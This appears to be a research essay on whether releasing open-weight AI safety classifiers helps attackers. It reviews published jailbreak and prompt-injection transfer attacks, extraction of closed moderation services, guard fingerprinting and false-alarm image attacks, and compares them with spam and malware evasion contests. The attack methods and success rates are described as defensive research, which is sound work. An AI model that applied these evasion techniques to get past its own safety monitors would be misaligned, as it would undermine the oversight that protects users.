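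To isolate the effect of the weights, a study has to hold the classifier fixed and change only what the attacker can see. Comparisons of open and closed models don't do this. *SoK* (2025) ran the same 16 attacks, none of which needs weights, on both kinds of chat model and got newly harmful answers at almost the same rate, 20.4% for the closed models and 21.2% for the open ones. But the two groups also differ in size, training and how their owners run them, and the paper warns against attributing differences to access alone. Studies that develop an attack on one guard and use it against another, such as the one by McKenzie and colleagues or *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025), don't isolate the effect either, because they measure how well an attack transfers.

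### The missing experiment

No published study appears to attack a trained safety classifier with and without its weights at an equal budget, so nobody has cleanly measured the marginal uplift. The experiment would not be difficult to design. Take a guard that deployers really use, such as Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, put it in front of a main model, and give attackers one of three kinds of access:

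| Group | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | Whether the system blocks each input |
| Scores | The verdict and the guard's exact score |
| Weights | A private copy of the guard and of its base model, plus the verdicts |

The gap between the first and last groups measures how much the weights add over a product that only refuses. The gap between the last two groups measures how much they add over a service that already returns scores, and it should be smaller.

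All three groups need equal budgets, tested at several levels such as $10, $100 and $1,000 per attacker. The researchers should also record how many blocked inputs each attacker sends to the live system. Computing looks cheap with or without the weights, so a private copy may help attackers mainly by reducing how often they risk losing an account. A version of the test that closes an account after ten blocked inputs would show how large this benefit is.

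The attacks also need equal preparation. In *Claudini*, the agent's work raised the success of gradient attacks by more than 30 points. If researchers compared its best program with an ordinary, untuned search, they would credit the weights with the agent's improvements. The same agent should spend the same time improving the attack for each group. Human testers should also take part, with access to the weights assigned at random, because the Prompt Guard audit depended on noticing something rather than on a long calculation.

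Forty queries per group would be too few, because a study of that size could reliably detect a difference as large as 65% against 90% but would often miss much smaller ones. Telling 80% from 90% takes about 200 per group. The researchers should count wrong verdicts and harmful answers separately. They could then repeat the test on one copy with a private policy and another they had fine-tuned, to see how much of the advantage a deployer can remove.

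If attackers who saw only the guard's verdicts got 85% of queries through for $100 and those with the weights got 90%, publishing the weights would have helped attackers little. If those with only verdicts got no more than 40% through, the developer would have a good reason to keep its next guard private. At 50 minutes per attack, running 200 queries against gpt-oss-safeguard with the weights would take one GPU about a week, so any company that publishes guards could afford to run this test before a release.

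## Open classifiers as stand-ins for closed moderation services

An attacker who wants to get past a closed moderation service can't download its classifier. Publishing a different safety classifier helps this attacker only if inputs developed on it also get past the closed one. Researchers have shown that such transfer happens, but their experiments are much weaker evidence that it depends on published safety classifiers, because attackers can practise on other models and can often attack the closed service directly.

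### Why an evading input can transfer

A safety classifier learns which features of a text were associated with harmful labels in its training data. Some of those features are only rough signs of harm, so relying on them causes mistakes. Two classifiers that rely on the same features can make the same mistakes, even if different companies trained them.

Classifiers from different companies often have much in common. Much of the training data is public. Mistral took most of Shieldstral's examples from public datasets, and a company with a closed classifier can use the same datasets. Developers also start from the same few base models. Meta and the security company Protect AI built detectors from two versions of one public language model, DeBERTa, and a classifier tends to process text as its base model does. Policies also overlap, since most services restrict violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm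 content. Where the policies differ, an input may pass the surrogate only because the surrogate's policy allows it, and the target will then block it.

Related base models don't guarantee shared weaknesses, though. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors against eight attack methods that change words in a prompt. On average, the methods got 68% of prompt injections past the newer of Protect AI's two detectors but only 3% past Meta's Prompt Guard. The attacks adapted to each detector, so these figures don't measure transfer, but they show that detectors with closely related base models can differ greatly in how easy they are to fool. Training matters too, as Fenaux and colleagues found with hardened image models.

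A high transfer rate can also be misleading, because some of the inputs might have passed the closed service anyway. Two subtractions separate the effects:

help from a surrogate = success with the surrogate − success of the best attack without one

help from publication = success with an open guard − success of the best attack that needs no open guard

Suppose a hypothetical attacker gets 30% of requests past a closed service by probing it directly, 55% by practising on a general-purpose model, and 60% by practising on an open guard. Using a surrogate raises the attacker's success rate by up to 30 points, but publishing the guard adds only 5 points over the general-purpose model. Most studies of transfer report a figure like the 60% and omit at least one of the other two.

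### What else an attacker could practise on

Attackers have three main ways to get a surrogate, and only one of them requires a developer to publish a safety classifier.

| Surrogate | What the attacker needs | Main weakness | Needs a published safety classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open guard | A download | Its policy and training may differ from the target's | Yes |
| General open model, prompted to classify | A download and a written policy | Nobody trained it for this task | No |
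| Imitation made by model extraction | Many answers from the closed service | The owner may notice, and the copy may be poor | No |

McKenzie and colleagues gave Gemma 2, one of Google's open general-purpose models, a prompt containing a few worked examples of classification. It stopped attacks better than any of the purpose-built open guards they tested, including ShieldGemma, which Google had trained from the same model. Withholding every open guard would therefore still leave attackers with competent classifiers to practise on, though the result doesn't prove that Gemma 2 would be a better surrogate than those guards.

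An attacker can also put a closed service's public usage rules into the prompt of a general-purpose model. The same is possible with a safety classifier that accepts a policy as input, but not with one whose policy is fixed.

Model extraction should in principle produce the closest match to a closed service, because the attacker trains the copy on the service's outputs. But the attacker has to send the service many queries first, which gives its owner a chance to notice. Researchers used extraction on a commercial spam filter before they tried it on language-model guardrails.

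### An open detector against Azure Prompt Shields

Hackett and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an open detector helps in attacking a closed one. Their target, Prompt Shields in Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, returned a verdict but no score, so they used scores from Protect AI's open detector to guide changes to prompts aimed at Azure.

They compared this with the same eight methods run without the open detector, using 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. An attack counted as successful if Azure labelled the altered prompt as harmless. They also tried twelve simple character changes, which don't need the open detector. The table shows the average result for each group of methods.

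| Prompts sent to Azure | Injections that passed | Jailbreaks that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | about 41% | 10% |
| Word changes, no surrogate | 63.8% | 13.0% |
| Word changes guided by the open detector | 70.0% | 14.6% |
| Simple character changes, no surrogate | 72% | 60% |

The figure for unaltered injections seems to come from a larger set of 650 prompts, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. Even so, Azure missed a large share of the injections before anyone disguised them.

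The open detector added about 6 percentage points on injections, or about 29 more prompts out of 476. This is probably a real effect, since seven of the eight methods improved. On jailbreaks it added 1.6 points, roughly one more prompt out of 78. Hackett and colleagues report the changes in relative terms, which makes them look larger. For example, one method's 33% improvement on jailbreaks was a rise from 9 prompts to 12. Another method fell from 11 to 9.

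Averages also include methods that a sensible attacker would drop. The best method without the open detector got 70.0% of injections through, and the best with it got 73.1% through. For jailbreaks, the best result rose from 12 prompts without the detector to 15 with it. Choosing well among the eight methods therefore helped about as much as having the open detector.

The jailbreak comparison isn't a fair test of how much an open guard could help an attacker, because Protect AI says it did not train this detector to recognise jailbreaks. A surrogate trained for the task might have helped more. The attack also used only the detector's scores, not its gradients, so it left out much of what published weights provide. But a closed service that returned scores to its customers would have given the attacker the same kind of help.

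The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the idea that the open detector mattered. Character changes worked better on average than the guided attack, and the most successful of the twelve changes got every prompt past every detector in the study. An attacker who tried that change would have gained nothing from a surrogate. Hackett and colleagues checked that altered prompts still worked on the main model, but they say a more rigorous test is needed.

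This may no longer be true of Azure. The team first told the affected companies about the attacks in February 2024 and finished disclosure in April 2025, and Microsoft says it keeps adding defences to Prompt Shields. If Microsoft has dealt with the character changes, attackers would need harder methods, and the 6 points on injections would matter more.

The experiment also does not measure whether a surrogate reduces the number of queries an attacker must send to the real service, which may be its main benefit. Hackett and colleagues still sent every altered prompt to Azure for classification, and they assumed that Azure would neither limit queries nor act against the sender. They report success rates but not how many queries each attack used.

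### Practising on a general model

McKenzie and colleagues measured a much larger benefit from a surrogate that wasn't an open guard. They built the target themselves, using the prompted Gemma 2 classifier to check both the prompts sent to an open model, Qwen3-14B, and its answers. The requests came from ClearHarm, a small set of unambiguous requests for help in causing serious harm with weapons. An existing method of rewriting requests, used alone with 40 tries per request, got no harmful answers.

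They then tried two stronger attacks. In the direct attack, the attacker had black-box access and could tell whether the input check, the main model or the output check had stopped each attempt. In the transfer attack, the attacker could see only whether the target system as a whole had answered. They practised this attack on Qwen3 models prompted to act as classifiers, using a much simpler prompt than the target's.

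| | Direct attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers obtained | 71% of requests | 33% of requests |
| Computing (H100 GPU-hours) | 507 | 15 |
| Approximate cost | $1,000 | $30 |
| Surrogate | None | Prompted Qwen3 |

The transfer attack needed only 40 queries to the target per request, the same number as the rewriting method that had failed. Practising on a surrogate therefore raised success from zero to a third without additional queries to the target. This is far more than the 6-point increase in the Azure experiment, although the results are only roughly comparable because McKenzie and colleagues counted harmful answers and Hackett and colleagues counted wrong verdicts.

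Compared with the direct attack, using a surrogate probably reduces queries even more than it reduces computing. McKenzie and colleagues don't give a total for the direct attack, but their settings imply roughly 260,000 submissions in a single run against the input check, and they made 20 such runs. They could do this because the target was on their own machines. The operator of a commercial service would almost certainly notice that many submissions. Other direct attacks need far fewer queries. Hayase and colleagues got past OpenAI's moderation service with 320, so a surrogate wouldn't always save this many.

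Several details make both results look better than an attacker could expect. The 71% came from the best of four finished attacks. The costs leave out what McKenzie and colleagues describe as considerable experimentation to find good settings. They also chose the transferred inputs by checking which ones worked on the target's individual classifiers. A real attacker who saw only the system's final response would have to test combinations on the live service, and so would need more than 40 queries.

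McKenzie and colleagues used the surrogate's scores but not its gradients, even though they had the weights. Its base model and prompt also differed from the target's. An attacker with a surrogate more like the target and a stronger method might exceed 33%.

In the experiment, the output classifier checked each answer only after it was complete. A classifier that checks an answer as the model writes it can stop the answer partway. McKenzie and colleagues couldn't make their transferred inputs work under that condition, so they expect the transfer attack to fail against such classifiers. However, a user may still see the start of several harmful answers before the classifier stops them, and then piece the fragments together.

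McKenzie and colleagues also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one layer of protection at a time. This supports the direct approach but doesn't show that inputs developed on a surrogate would transfer to either product.

This experiment is often the strongest evidence offered that surrogates are dangerous, but it is weak evidence against publishing guards, because its surrogate, Qwen3, is a general model that attackers could use even if no company had ever released a safety classifier. The paper's advice against publishing close relatives of a private classifier may still be sound, since attacks might well transfer better from a close relative than from a differently prompted model made by another company. To find out how much better, someone would have to repeat the experiment with an open guard as the surrogate and compare the result with the 33%.

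### Imitating the closed service

*DUALBREACH* (Huang, Xiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to get a prompt past a safety classifier and also make the main model give a harmful answer. For cases where the attacker can't see inside the classifier, the paper tests developing prompts against either Meta's open Llama Guard 3 or a copy trained on the closed classifier's answers.

Prompts developed on Llama Guard 3 very often passed OpenAI's moderation service. The table shows the share that passed for each of three standard collections of harmful requests, using 100 requests from each.

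| Prompts sent to OpenAI's service | AdvBench | Do-Not-Answer | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94% | 86% | 99% |
| Developed on Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewritten by an older method that uses no guard | 100% | 100% | 100% |

OpenAI's service already passed nearly all of the unaltered requests, so using Llama Guard 3 as a surrogate could raise the pass rate by at most 14 percentage points on one collection and 1 point on another. The older rewriting method did just as well without a surrogate. The 100% transfer rate is therefore no evidence that publishing Llama Guard 3 helped anyone get past OpenAI's service, though this test couldn't have shown much help even if there had been some.

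Google's moderation service was harder to evade. In one of the three collections, the attack raised the share of prompts that passed from 30% for the unaltered requests to 45%. In the other two, it lowered the share slightly, from 46% to 43% and from 47% to 41%. This is a counterexample to the idea that an attack that works on one classifier will generally work on others.

#### How good the copies were

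Huang and colleagues trained their copy of OpenAI's service on answers to 1,100 queries and their copy of Google's on 1,600. A person could collect that many answers in an afternoon. An attacker who reused the OpenAI copy for 1,000 attack prompts would average only 1.1 queries per prompt. Many of the queries could look innocent, because the training texts included Yelp reviews and trivia questions along with harmful requests. An owner who watches only for repeated attempts at the same harmful request might therefore miss the extraction.

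The copies' accuracy is harder to judge. Huang and colleagues checked whether each copy allowed about the same share of prompts as the real service. On three collections of unaltered requests, one copy of OpenAI's service allowed 100%, 94% and 100%, while the original allowed 94%, 86% and 99%. Because the original blocked so few requests, a program that allowed everything would also have come within 14 points on each collection. Similar rates are therefore weak evidence that the copy would block the same prompts.

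The copies of Google's service did worse. The two trained on 1,600 answers passed between 55% and 73% of the unaltered requests, while Google's service passed between 30% and 47%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the threshold was part of the problem, because Google's service returns risk scores but doesn't set the score at which content counts as unsafe, and they used 0.5. An attacker who practised on either copy would often think a prompt was ready when Google's service would still block it.

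Huang and colleagues also put GPT-4 behind OpenAI's moderation service and practised on a copy of that service. They obtained harmful answers for 91% of requests, compared with 74% for the older rewriting method, and needed an average of 3.7 queries per success instead of 7.8. The copy probably contributed little to this improvement, because the older method's prompts had all passed OpenAI's service on the first try in the earlier test. Its failures here must therefore have come mostly from GPT-4 refusing to help. The researchers also practised the new attack on an open main model, which would better explain the improvement.

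They present the open guard and the trained copy as alternatives, and say that the attack still works well in most cases when the attacker practises on Llama Guard 3 instead of the copy. They don't appear to compare the two against the same closed service with everything else held equal. That comparison would especially help a developer deciding whether to publish, because attackers could still make a copy by extraction even if every open guard and general model were no longer online.

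#### A claim of 92% agreement

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for extraction in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*. They report copying the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, for less than $85 in fees. If a copy agreed with ChatGPT's safety checks 92% of the time, attackers would have little use for an open classifier.

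Yao and colleagues got the 0.92 by giving the copies a multiple-choice questionnaire about values, covering nine areas of philosophy and ethics, and comparing their answers with those of the commercial products. Agreement on these questions doesn't show whether a copy and the product would block the same requests. The figure would also be more informative alongside the same open model's score before any training, since most commercial and open chat models probably give similar answers to questions about values.

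Yao and colleagues targeted complete chat products, not separate classifiers, and could see only the final responses. A refusal may come from the main model's training or from a classifier in front of it. To copy this combined behaviour, they retrained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to imitate it.

In another test, closer to what an attacker would care about, they sent jailbreak prompts to ChatGPT and the copy and used Llama Guard to score how harmful the responses were. ChatGPT averaged 0.025 and the copy 0.201. With GPT-4o as the judge, the scores were 0.170 and 0.375. The training made the copy safer than the competing extraction methods did, but still much less safe than ChatGPT on these prompts. The gap was smaller on prompt injections.

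Yao and colleagues also report that a copy trained on jailbreaks could recognise prompt injections, and vice versa, which they call good "transferability". They don't report using the copy to develop inputs that got past ChatGPT. The $85 covers fees for using the commercial products but not the graphics processors that trained the copy, which an attacker could rent cheaply.

Their results show that extraction is affordable, but not that it gives an attacker a good surrogate, so an open guard could still be more useful than an extracted copy. McKenzie and colleagues' prompted Qwen3 has the best record of the three surrogates because it is the only one that clearly turned a failing attack into a successful one.

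### Finding out which classifier a service uses

A moderation service that appears closed may still run an open-weight classifier. An attacker who can identify that classifier can download it and test attacks on it directly, so the attack doesn't have to transfer from a different model.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, developed a way to identify the guard protecting an AI agent using only black-box access. The method sends the agent test prompts designed for particular guards and examines its responses, with separate tests for input and output guards. Identification is hard because the main model may refuse a prompt by itself and the agent may use more than one guard. Across agents protected by four open guards, the method identified the guard with perfect accuracy in several scenarios.

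Deployers therefore can't count on keeping their choice of guard secret. Publishing a guard's weights directly helps this kind of attack, because identifying the guard is much less useful to attackers who can't get a copy.

The results cover only open guards. Yang and colleagues chose from four known candidates, but a commercial service may run a classifier that no attacker has considered, and the attacker might then learn only that none of the candidates matches. If a deployer has fine-tuned an open guard, the tests might still identify its family, and the attacker would then know which public model to start from. Alternatively, the fine-tuning might have changed the guard's responses enough to hide its family. Testing fine-tuned guards would show deployers whether following Meta's advice to train Prompt Guard further also hides which model they started from.

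### From gpt-oss-safeguard to OpenAI's products

The question of transfer is most pressing for gpt-oss-safeguard, because OpenAI built it on the same approach as its internal Safety Reasoner. None of the transfer experiments above shows whether inputs that fool the open model also fool OpenAI's products. Hackett et al. and Huang et al. ran their tests before the model's release in October 2025, and McKenzie et al. developed their attacks on Qwen3.

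Some attacks developed on gpt-oss-safeguard may transfer to Safety Reasoner, because an attacker can give the open model OpenAI's public usage rules as its policy, and OpenAI may have trained both models on similar data. Transfer is uncertain because OpenAI keeps some of its policies private and can retrain Safety Reasoner without announcing it. The free Moderation API, which OpenAI offers to outside developers, uses a 2024 model that scores content against fixed categories. gpt-oss-safeguard is therefore probably a better surrogate for the checks inside ChatGPT or Sora than for the Moderation API.

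OpenAI's layered design could help an attacker. Where Safety Reasoner reviews only what smaller classifiers flag, and nothing else checks the content, an input gets through if the small classifiers miss it or Safety Reasoner wrongly clears it. An attacker who could reliably fool Safety Reasoner would not need to know anything about the small classifiers, though the main model could still refuse.

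OpenAI is in a good position to measure the transfer, and it has an unusually good control because it published the general-purpose gpt-oss models before the guards it trained from them. Testers could develop one set of inputs on gpt-oss-safeguard and another on the matching gpt-oss model, prompted with the same policy, using the same time and computing for each. They could then run both sets through Safety Reasoner. Any extra success of the first set would show how much publishing the safety classifier helps attackers, beyond any help from the general model.

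A third set of inputs should come from attacking Safety Reasoner directly, using only its verdicts. Davies and colleagues have already used this method to get past the classifier that checks inputs to GPT-5. If direct attacks also succeed almost every time on Safety Reasoner, publication would mainly reduce the number of queries attackers need.

### Making a classifier block harmless content

A surrogate could also help someone who wants a classifier to block too much. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone alters harmless pictures too slightly for people to notice, then spreads them on social media or image-sharing sites. When other people download the pictures and use them in ordinary requests, the classifier rejects the requests as unsafe. The attacker might be a competitor who wants a service to seem unreliable. Shi and colleagues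 warn that users frustrated by repeated false alarms may turn the safety checks off.

The attack succeeded up to 84% of the time on four guard models that check images and text together. The attacker doesn't know what people will write alongside the images, so the attack is designed to work with many requests and was tested with simulated users.

The attack depends on white-box access to the guard, which Shi and colleagues consider realistic because anyone can download models such as Llama Guard 3 Vision. The 84% figure therefore applies to a deployer who runs one of these guards, and doesn't show whether a closed service such as OpenAI's would flag the same pictures.

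Publishing classifier weights may help attackers more with forcing false alarms than with evasion. Unlike someone trying to evade a filter, a person who spreads pictures altered to trigger it never has to contact the service. Innocent users submit the pictures from ordinary accounts, so account bans would punish the wrong people. The service's owner has no attacker account to watch and therefore loses much of the advantage a closed service normally has over a downloaded classifier.

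Transfer would also matter because public pictures end up in many services, and an attacker can't choose which classifier will check them. If the pictures worked on several guards, they could cause trouble beyond the deployers of a single guard and disrupt closed services that the attacker had never tested. Shi and colleagues have published their code, so the owner of a closed service could use an open guard to produce such pictures and see how many the service's own classifier wrongly blocks.

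## What spam and malware filtering show

Most published attacks on safety classifiers come from researchers and are only a few years old. People with money at stake have been trying to get past spam filters and antivirus programs for decades. Some developers of these programs publish how they work, while others keep it secret.

### SpamAssassin's public rules

SpamAssassin is a free spam filter that checks a message's text and headers and combines the results with other evidence, such as lists of known spam sources. Each matching rule changes the message's score, and the filter normally treats a message as spam if its score reaches 5 points. Because anyone can download the filter, spammers can test messages on their own copies before sending them. In a 2004 mailing-list post, *SA rules adjustment*, Desrosiers claimed that spammers were already doing this but gave no evidence.

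SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* acknowledges that some spammers, especially phishing gangs, track its published rules, but says that many don't. One rule, which looks for a line from a 1990s chain letter, was still catching spam years later. Other rules detect side effects of the software that sends the spam. Most spammers don't write this software, so a new rule keeps working until the software's maker responds and customers upgrade. That can take months, and some spammers use old versions for years.

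In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), Justin Mason, one of the project's developers, tracked how well a public rule kept working. The rule, which checked message formatting, matched 17.5% of the project's spam collection and no legitimate mail. It entered the public source code in May 2004 and a released version that September. It worked about equally well during those four months, then declined slowly, and still caught a good portion of spam in May 2005. Mason chose this rule to show that very successful ones can last, so it may not be typical. He also suspected that spammers cared much more about getting past AOL's filters, which protected far more people.

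Loren Wilton reports a very different experience in SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*. He says that when someone posts a rule's text on the users' mailing list, the rule usually loses about 80% of its effectiveness within 16 hours and is nearly useless within a week. Yet rules that anyone could download didn't lose effectiveness this way, which he found "moderately strange". He gives no data. If he is right, attackers may ignore public information until someone draws their attention to it. Publishing a guard's weights might then do little harm until someone releases a convenient tool for evading it.

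AOL kept its spam filtering system secret, but spammers still found a way around it. In 2002 and 2003, they adopted a new evasion trick that the makers of a spam-sending program had added to get past AOL's system. SpamAssassin's developers assumed the trick was aimed at public filters until they read the program's documentation. They think spammers worked out how AOL's system operated by trial and error, possibly using test accounts.

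Even Mason, who defends open rules, would keep information secret if it could help convict a major spammer. He also mentions other ways to keep up with spammers, but adds, "let's not talk about them here".

### Spam filters with and without feedback

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured the effort needed to evade a secret filter, which these accounts don't give. They tested two types of filter, trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both types add up a weight for each word in a message and block the message if the total is too high. A "good word" lowers the total because it is common in legitimate mail.

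Lowd and Meek counted how many good words an attacker must add to get half of the currently blocked spam through. They scaled the weights so that a total of −1 was enough, which gives

words needed = 1 ÷ average strength of the words added

An attacker without feedback has to guess good words from public text, while one with feedback can send test messages and see the verdicts. Lowd and Meek didn't test an attacker who had the weights, but they report the strongest weight in each filter, which gives a lower bound on how many words that attacker would need. The strongest weight in the naive Bayes filter is −0.1329, so the attacker would need at least 8 words. In the maximum entropy filter it is −0.6346, so the minimum is 2.

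| What the attacker has | Naive Bayes: words needed | Test messages | Maximum entropy: words needed | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Verdicts, quick search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Verdicts, thorough search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |
| Weights (calculated minimum) | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The figures without feedback are too favourable to the attacker. They come from the best of four collections of public text, and the best collection for one filter was the worst for the other. An attacker who chose badly would need 257 words for naive Bayes or 735 for maximum entropy, and couldn't tell without feedback which choice was bad.

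Against the maximum entropy filter, the thorough search used only the filter's verdicts to cut the number of words needed from 149 to 9. Having the weights could save at most 7 more words. The larger saving would be in testing, at about 69,000 messages. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable to get 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The weights would therefore help most against a small target, or one whose owner limits testing.

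These numbers don't carry over directly to safety classifiers. In a filter that adds up word weights, an attacker can read almost directly from the published weights which words to add, whereas learning anything useful from a neural network's weights takes a lot of computing. But simple filters also reveal more to people who only send queries. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* describes efficient ways to reverse-engineer such filters without access to the weights.

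#### Retraining against the attack

The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. Before retraining, the thorough attack cut blocked spam by 87% for naive Bayes and 99.9% for maximum entropy. They then added disguised spam to the training data and repeated the attack on other messages. Each retrained filter blocked within 1.5% of what the original had blocked with no attack.

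However, the attacker used the same list of good words before and after the filter was retrained and had no chance to find new ones. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

### Copying Proofpoint's filter from its scores

Researchers were able to imitate part of Proofpoint's closed email filter because email headers showed its scores, which revealed much more than a verdict would have. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, explains that attackers could collect these scores, build a "copy-cat" model and use what they learned from it to write emails that scored well.

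Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much this would help. The score came from an intermediate step in one spam engine, and the product didn't use it directly to block mail. Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also run a newer engine that scores mail differently for each recipient. The company rated the flaw's severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. Proofpoint has an interest in playing down the problem, but the researchers' copy of one engine would not have shown an attacker how the whole product behaved.

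The attacker also had to get the scores back. Proofpoint says this could happen when a customer's system bounced mail sent to a non-existent address and left the score in the headers. Customers could stop those bounces or remove the scores from all mail, which Proofpoint says wouldn't make the filter less effective. A company that discovers its scores are useful to attackers can stop exposing them within a day, but it can't take back weights it has published.

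### Cylance's closed malware detector

On 18 July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber announced a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that in Skylight's tests the method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs from May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that tracks software flaws, puts the reported success rate at about 85% and says the method worked only 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests. The centre considered the attack easy enough for unsophisticated people to carry out.

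Cylance hadn't published its model. According to SC Media, Skylight studied the product's logs, reverse-engineered its code, read patents, and watched public talks about it. The product gave each file a score from −1000 to +1000, so the researchers could see how much an alteration helped.

This is strong evidence that a secret design can fail, but CylancePROTECT was less secret than a service like OpenAI's Moderation API. Customers ran it on their own computers, so the researchers could take it apart in private. The case is therefore a better guide to classifiers that companies ship inside an app without publishing the weights than to classifiers available only through an API.

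#### The repair

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, confirmed the problem and promised customers an automatic fix. It then denied that the bypass was universal, saying it affected one component in certain circumstances. By 21 July it had fixed the scoring on its own servers, and it planned to update the software on customers' computers over the next few days.

Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had made tampering easier to detect, strengthened the model and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The center expected this to stop Skylight's particular attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough to exploit. An update to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reported that the attack still worked on Cylance's home edition on 7 September, seven weeks after the company began repairs.

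A company can fix a classifier on its own servers faster than it can fix copies on other people's machines, even if it has kept the weights private and can send automatic updates.

### The malware evasion competitions

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competitions come closer to comparing attackers with and without weights. Contestants received malicious programs and tried to alter them to evade several malware detectors while keeping the programs working. The organisers gave contestants the detectors' weights in 2019 but not in 2020.

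#### The 2019 round

Contestants tried to get 50 programs past three detectors. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) reports that several researchers got past all three detectors at once and that "dozens of other researchers achieved high scores". MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, from one of the organisers, gives a lower figure, with 11 of about 70 registrants beating at least one detector.

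Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* says that none of the three detectors was fit for real use and that the organisers had adjusted the thresholds so that they caught every program in the contest. As a result, two of the three flagged more than half of harmless files. No one would deploy such a detector, but it is also harder to evade than one with a normal threshold, so the contest may have made evasion look easier or harder than it is.

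#### The 2020 round

In 2020, contestants could submit files but see only each detector's verdict. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that about 60 people registered and five (about 8%) beat at least one detector while keeping the malware working. The 2019 rate was 16%, according to MRG Effitas' figures. The drop is consistent with the weights having helped, but with so few successes it could easily be chance.

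The winning team got all 50 programs past all three detectors. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020), in *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*, give the results:

| Team | Successful evasions, out of 150 | Queries | Queries per evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 150 | 741 | 4.94 |
| Second | 47 | 162 | 3.4 |
| Third | 44 | 150 | 3.4 |
| Fourth | 1 | 78 | 78 |

The organisers had made one of the three detectors public, and the winners had built another themselves. The winners knew nothing about the third detector in advance but still got every program past it, so black-box access was enough for a skilled team. It may not have been enough for everyone else, since the runner-up managed fewer than a third as many evasions, though skill probably explains some of that gap.

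The contest also gave some evidence that the winners' alterations worked against closed products. CUJO AI ran ten of the original programs through VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, and on average 79% of the products detected them. For the winners' altered versions, the figure fell to 62%, although the winners hadn't been trying to fool those products. But when CUJO AI repackaged the originals with an ordinary commercial program, detection fell to 53%. In this small test, as in the Azure experiment, a simple method that required no practice on a detector worked better than alterations developed against one.

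#### The 2021 round

More than 120 people registered for the 2021 MLSEC competition, and contestants built all six malware detectors. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that for the first time nobody achieved a perfect score against the detectors. The top contestants got between 25 and 32 programs past every detector. The best detectors let through less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 files that contestants had designed to evade them.

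The contestants who did best at attack had also done best at defence. CUJO AI says that knowing their own detectors gave them "a slight edge" over other teams. The organisers didn't measure this, but their impression is the closest any round comes to an estimate of how much inside knowledge helped. Having the weights may help attackers more than this suggests, because each team knew at most some of the six detectors and had to beat them all.

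In a separate contest that year, four participants got perfect scores against a set of phishing detectors, and most contestants needed only 5 to 8 queries for each success. The 2022 competition covered phishing detection and face recognition but not malware, according to Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), so it produced no malware results to compare with the earlier ones.

#### Why the rounds are not a clean experiment

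Many things besides access to the weights changed between 2019 and 2020. The 2020 detectors were better. When Ceschin and colleagues first tried an approach from the previous year, it scored 44 out of 150 and never got past the third detector. The malware was also different, and some contestants had another year of experience.

In 2020, the organisers used the number of queries to break ties, and CUJO AI noticed that contestants became more cautious about submitting files. Contestants may therefore have made few queries because they were trying to save them, which they had no reason to do in 2019. For the last five days of the contest, a software error made the system accept altered programs that crashed, and the organisers had to withdraw first place from the apparent winner.

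The competitions still show that attackers can defeat a detector without its weights. In 2020, one team beat the unknown detector 50 times out of 50. The competitions don't show how much longer the team took than it would have with the weights.

#### When retraining backfires

Ceschin and colleagues also tested whether retraining would protect their own detector. They added 594 evasive files from the 2019 contest to its training data. The retrained detector caught all of their new evasive files, none of which the original had caught. But it flagged 78.54% of harmless Windows programs, up from 0.1%.

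Lowd and Meek's filters had recovered without this problem. According to Ceschin and colleagues, it arose because their disguised malware had the same features as ordinary software, so the detector couldn't reject one without rejecting the other. A safety classifier could have the same difficulty if evading inputs look like normal requests. Anthropic's retraining raised false alarms by a few percentage points, a result between these two but much closer to that of the spam filters.

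### Companies that publish and companies that hold back

Endgame, the security company that co-sponsored the 2019 competition and later joined Elastic, said it let people attack malware detectors in public because "there is no security by obscurity" and because developers could build better detectors once they knew how attackers might alter files. It also argued that any single protection can fail, so a product needs several layers. Elastic opened its detection rules to the public in 2020 so that outsiders could inspect and improve them.

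However, contestants received the weights of three open models, not those of Endgame's own commercial detector, MalwareScore, which Elastic describes as a machine-learning model of the same general kind. Endgame may have sincerely believed in public testing and still not wanted to publish the model its customers paid for.

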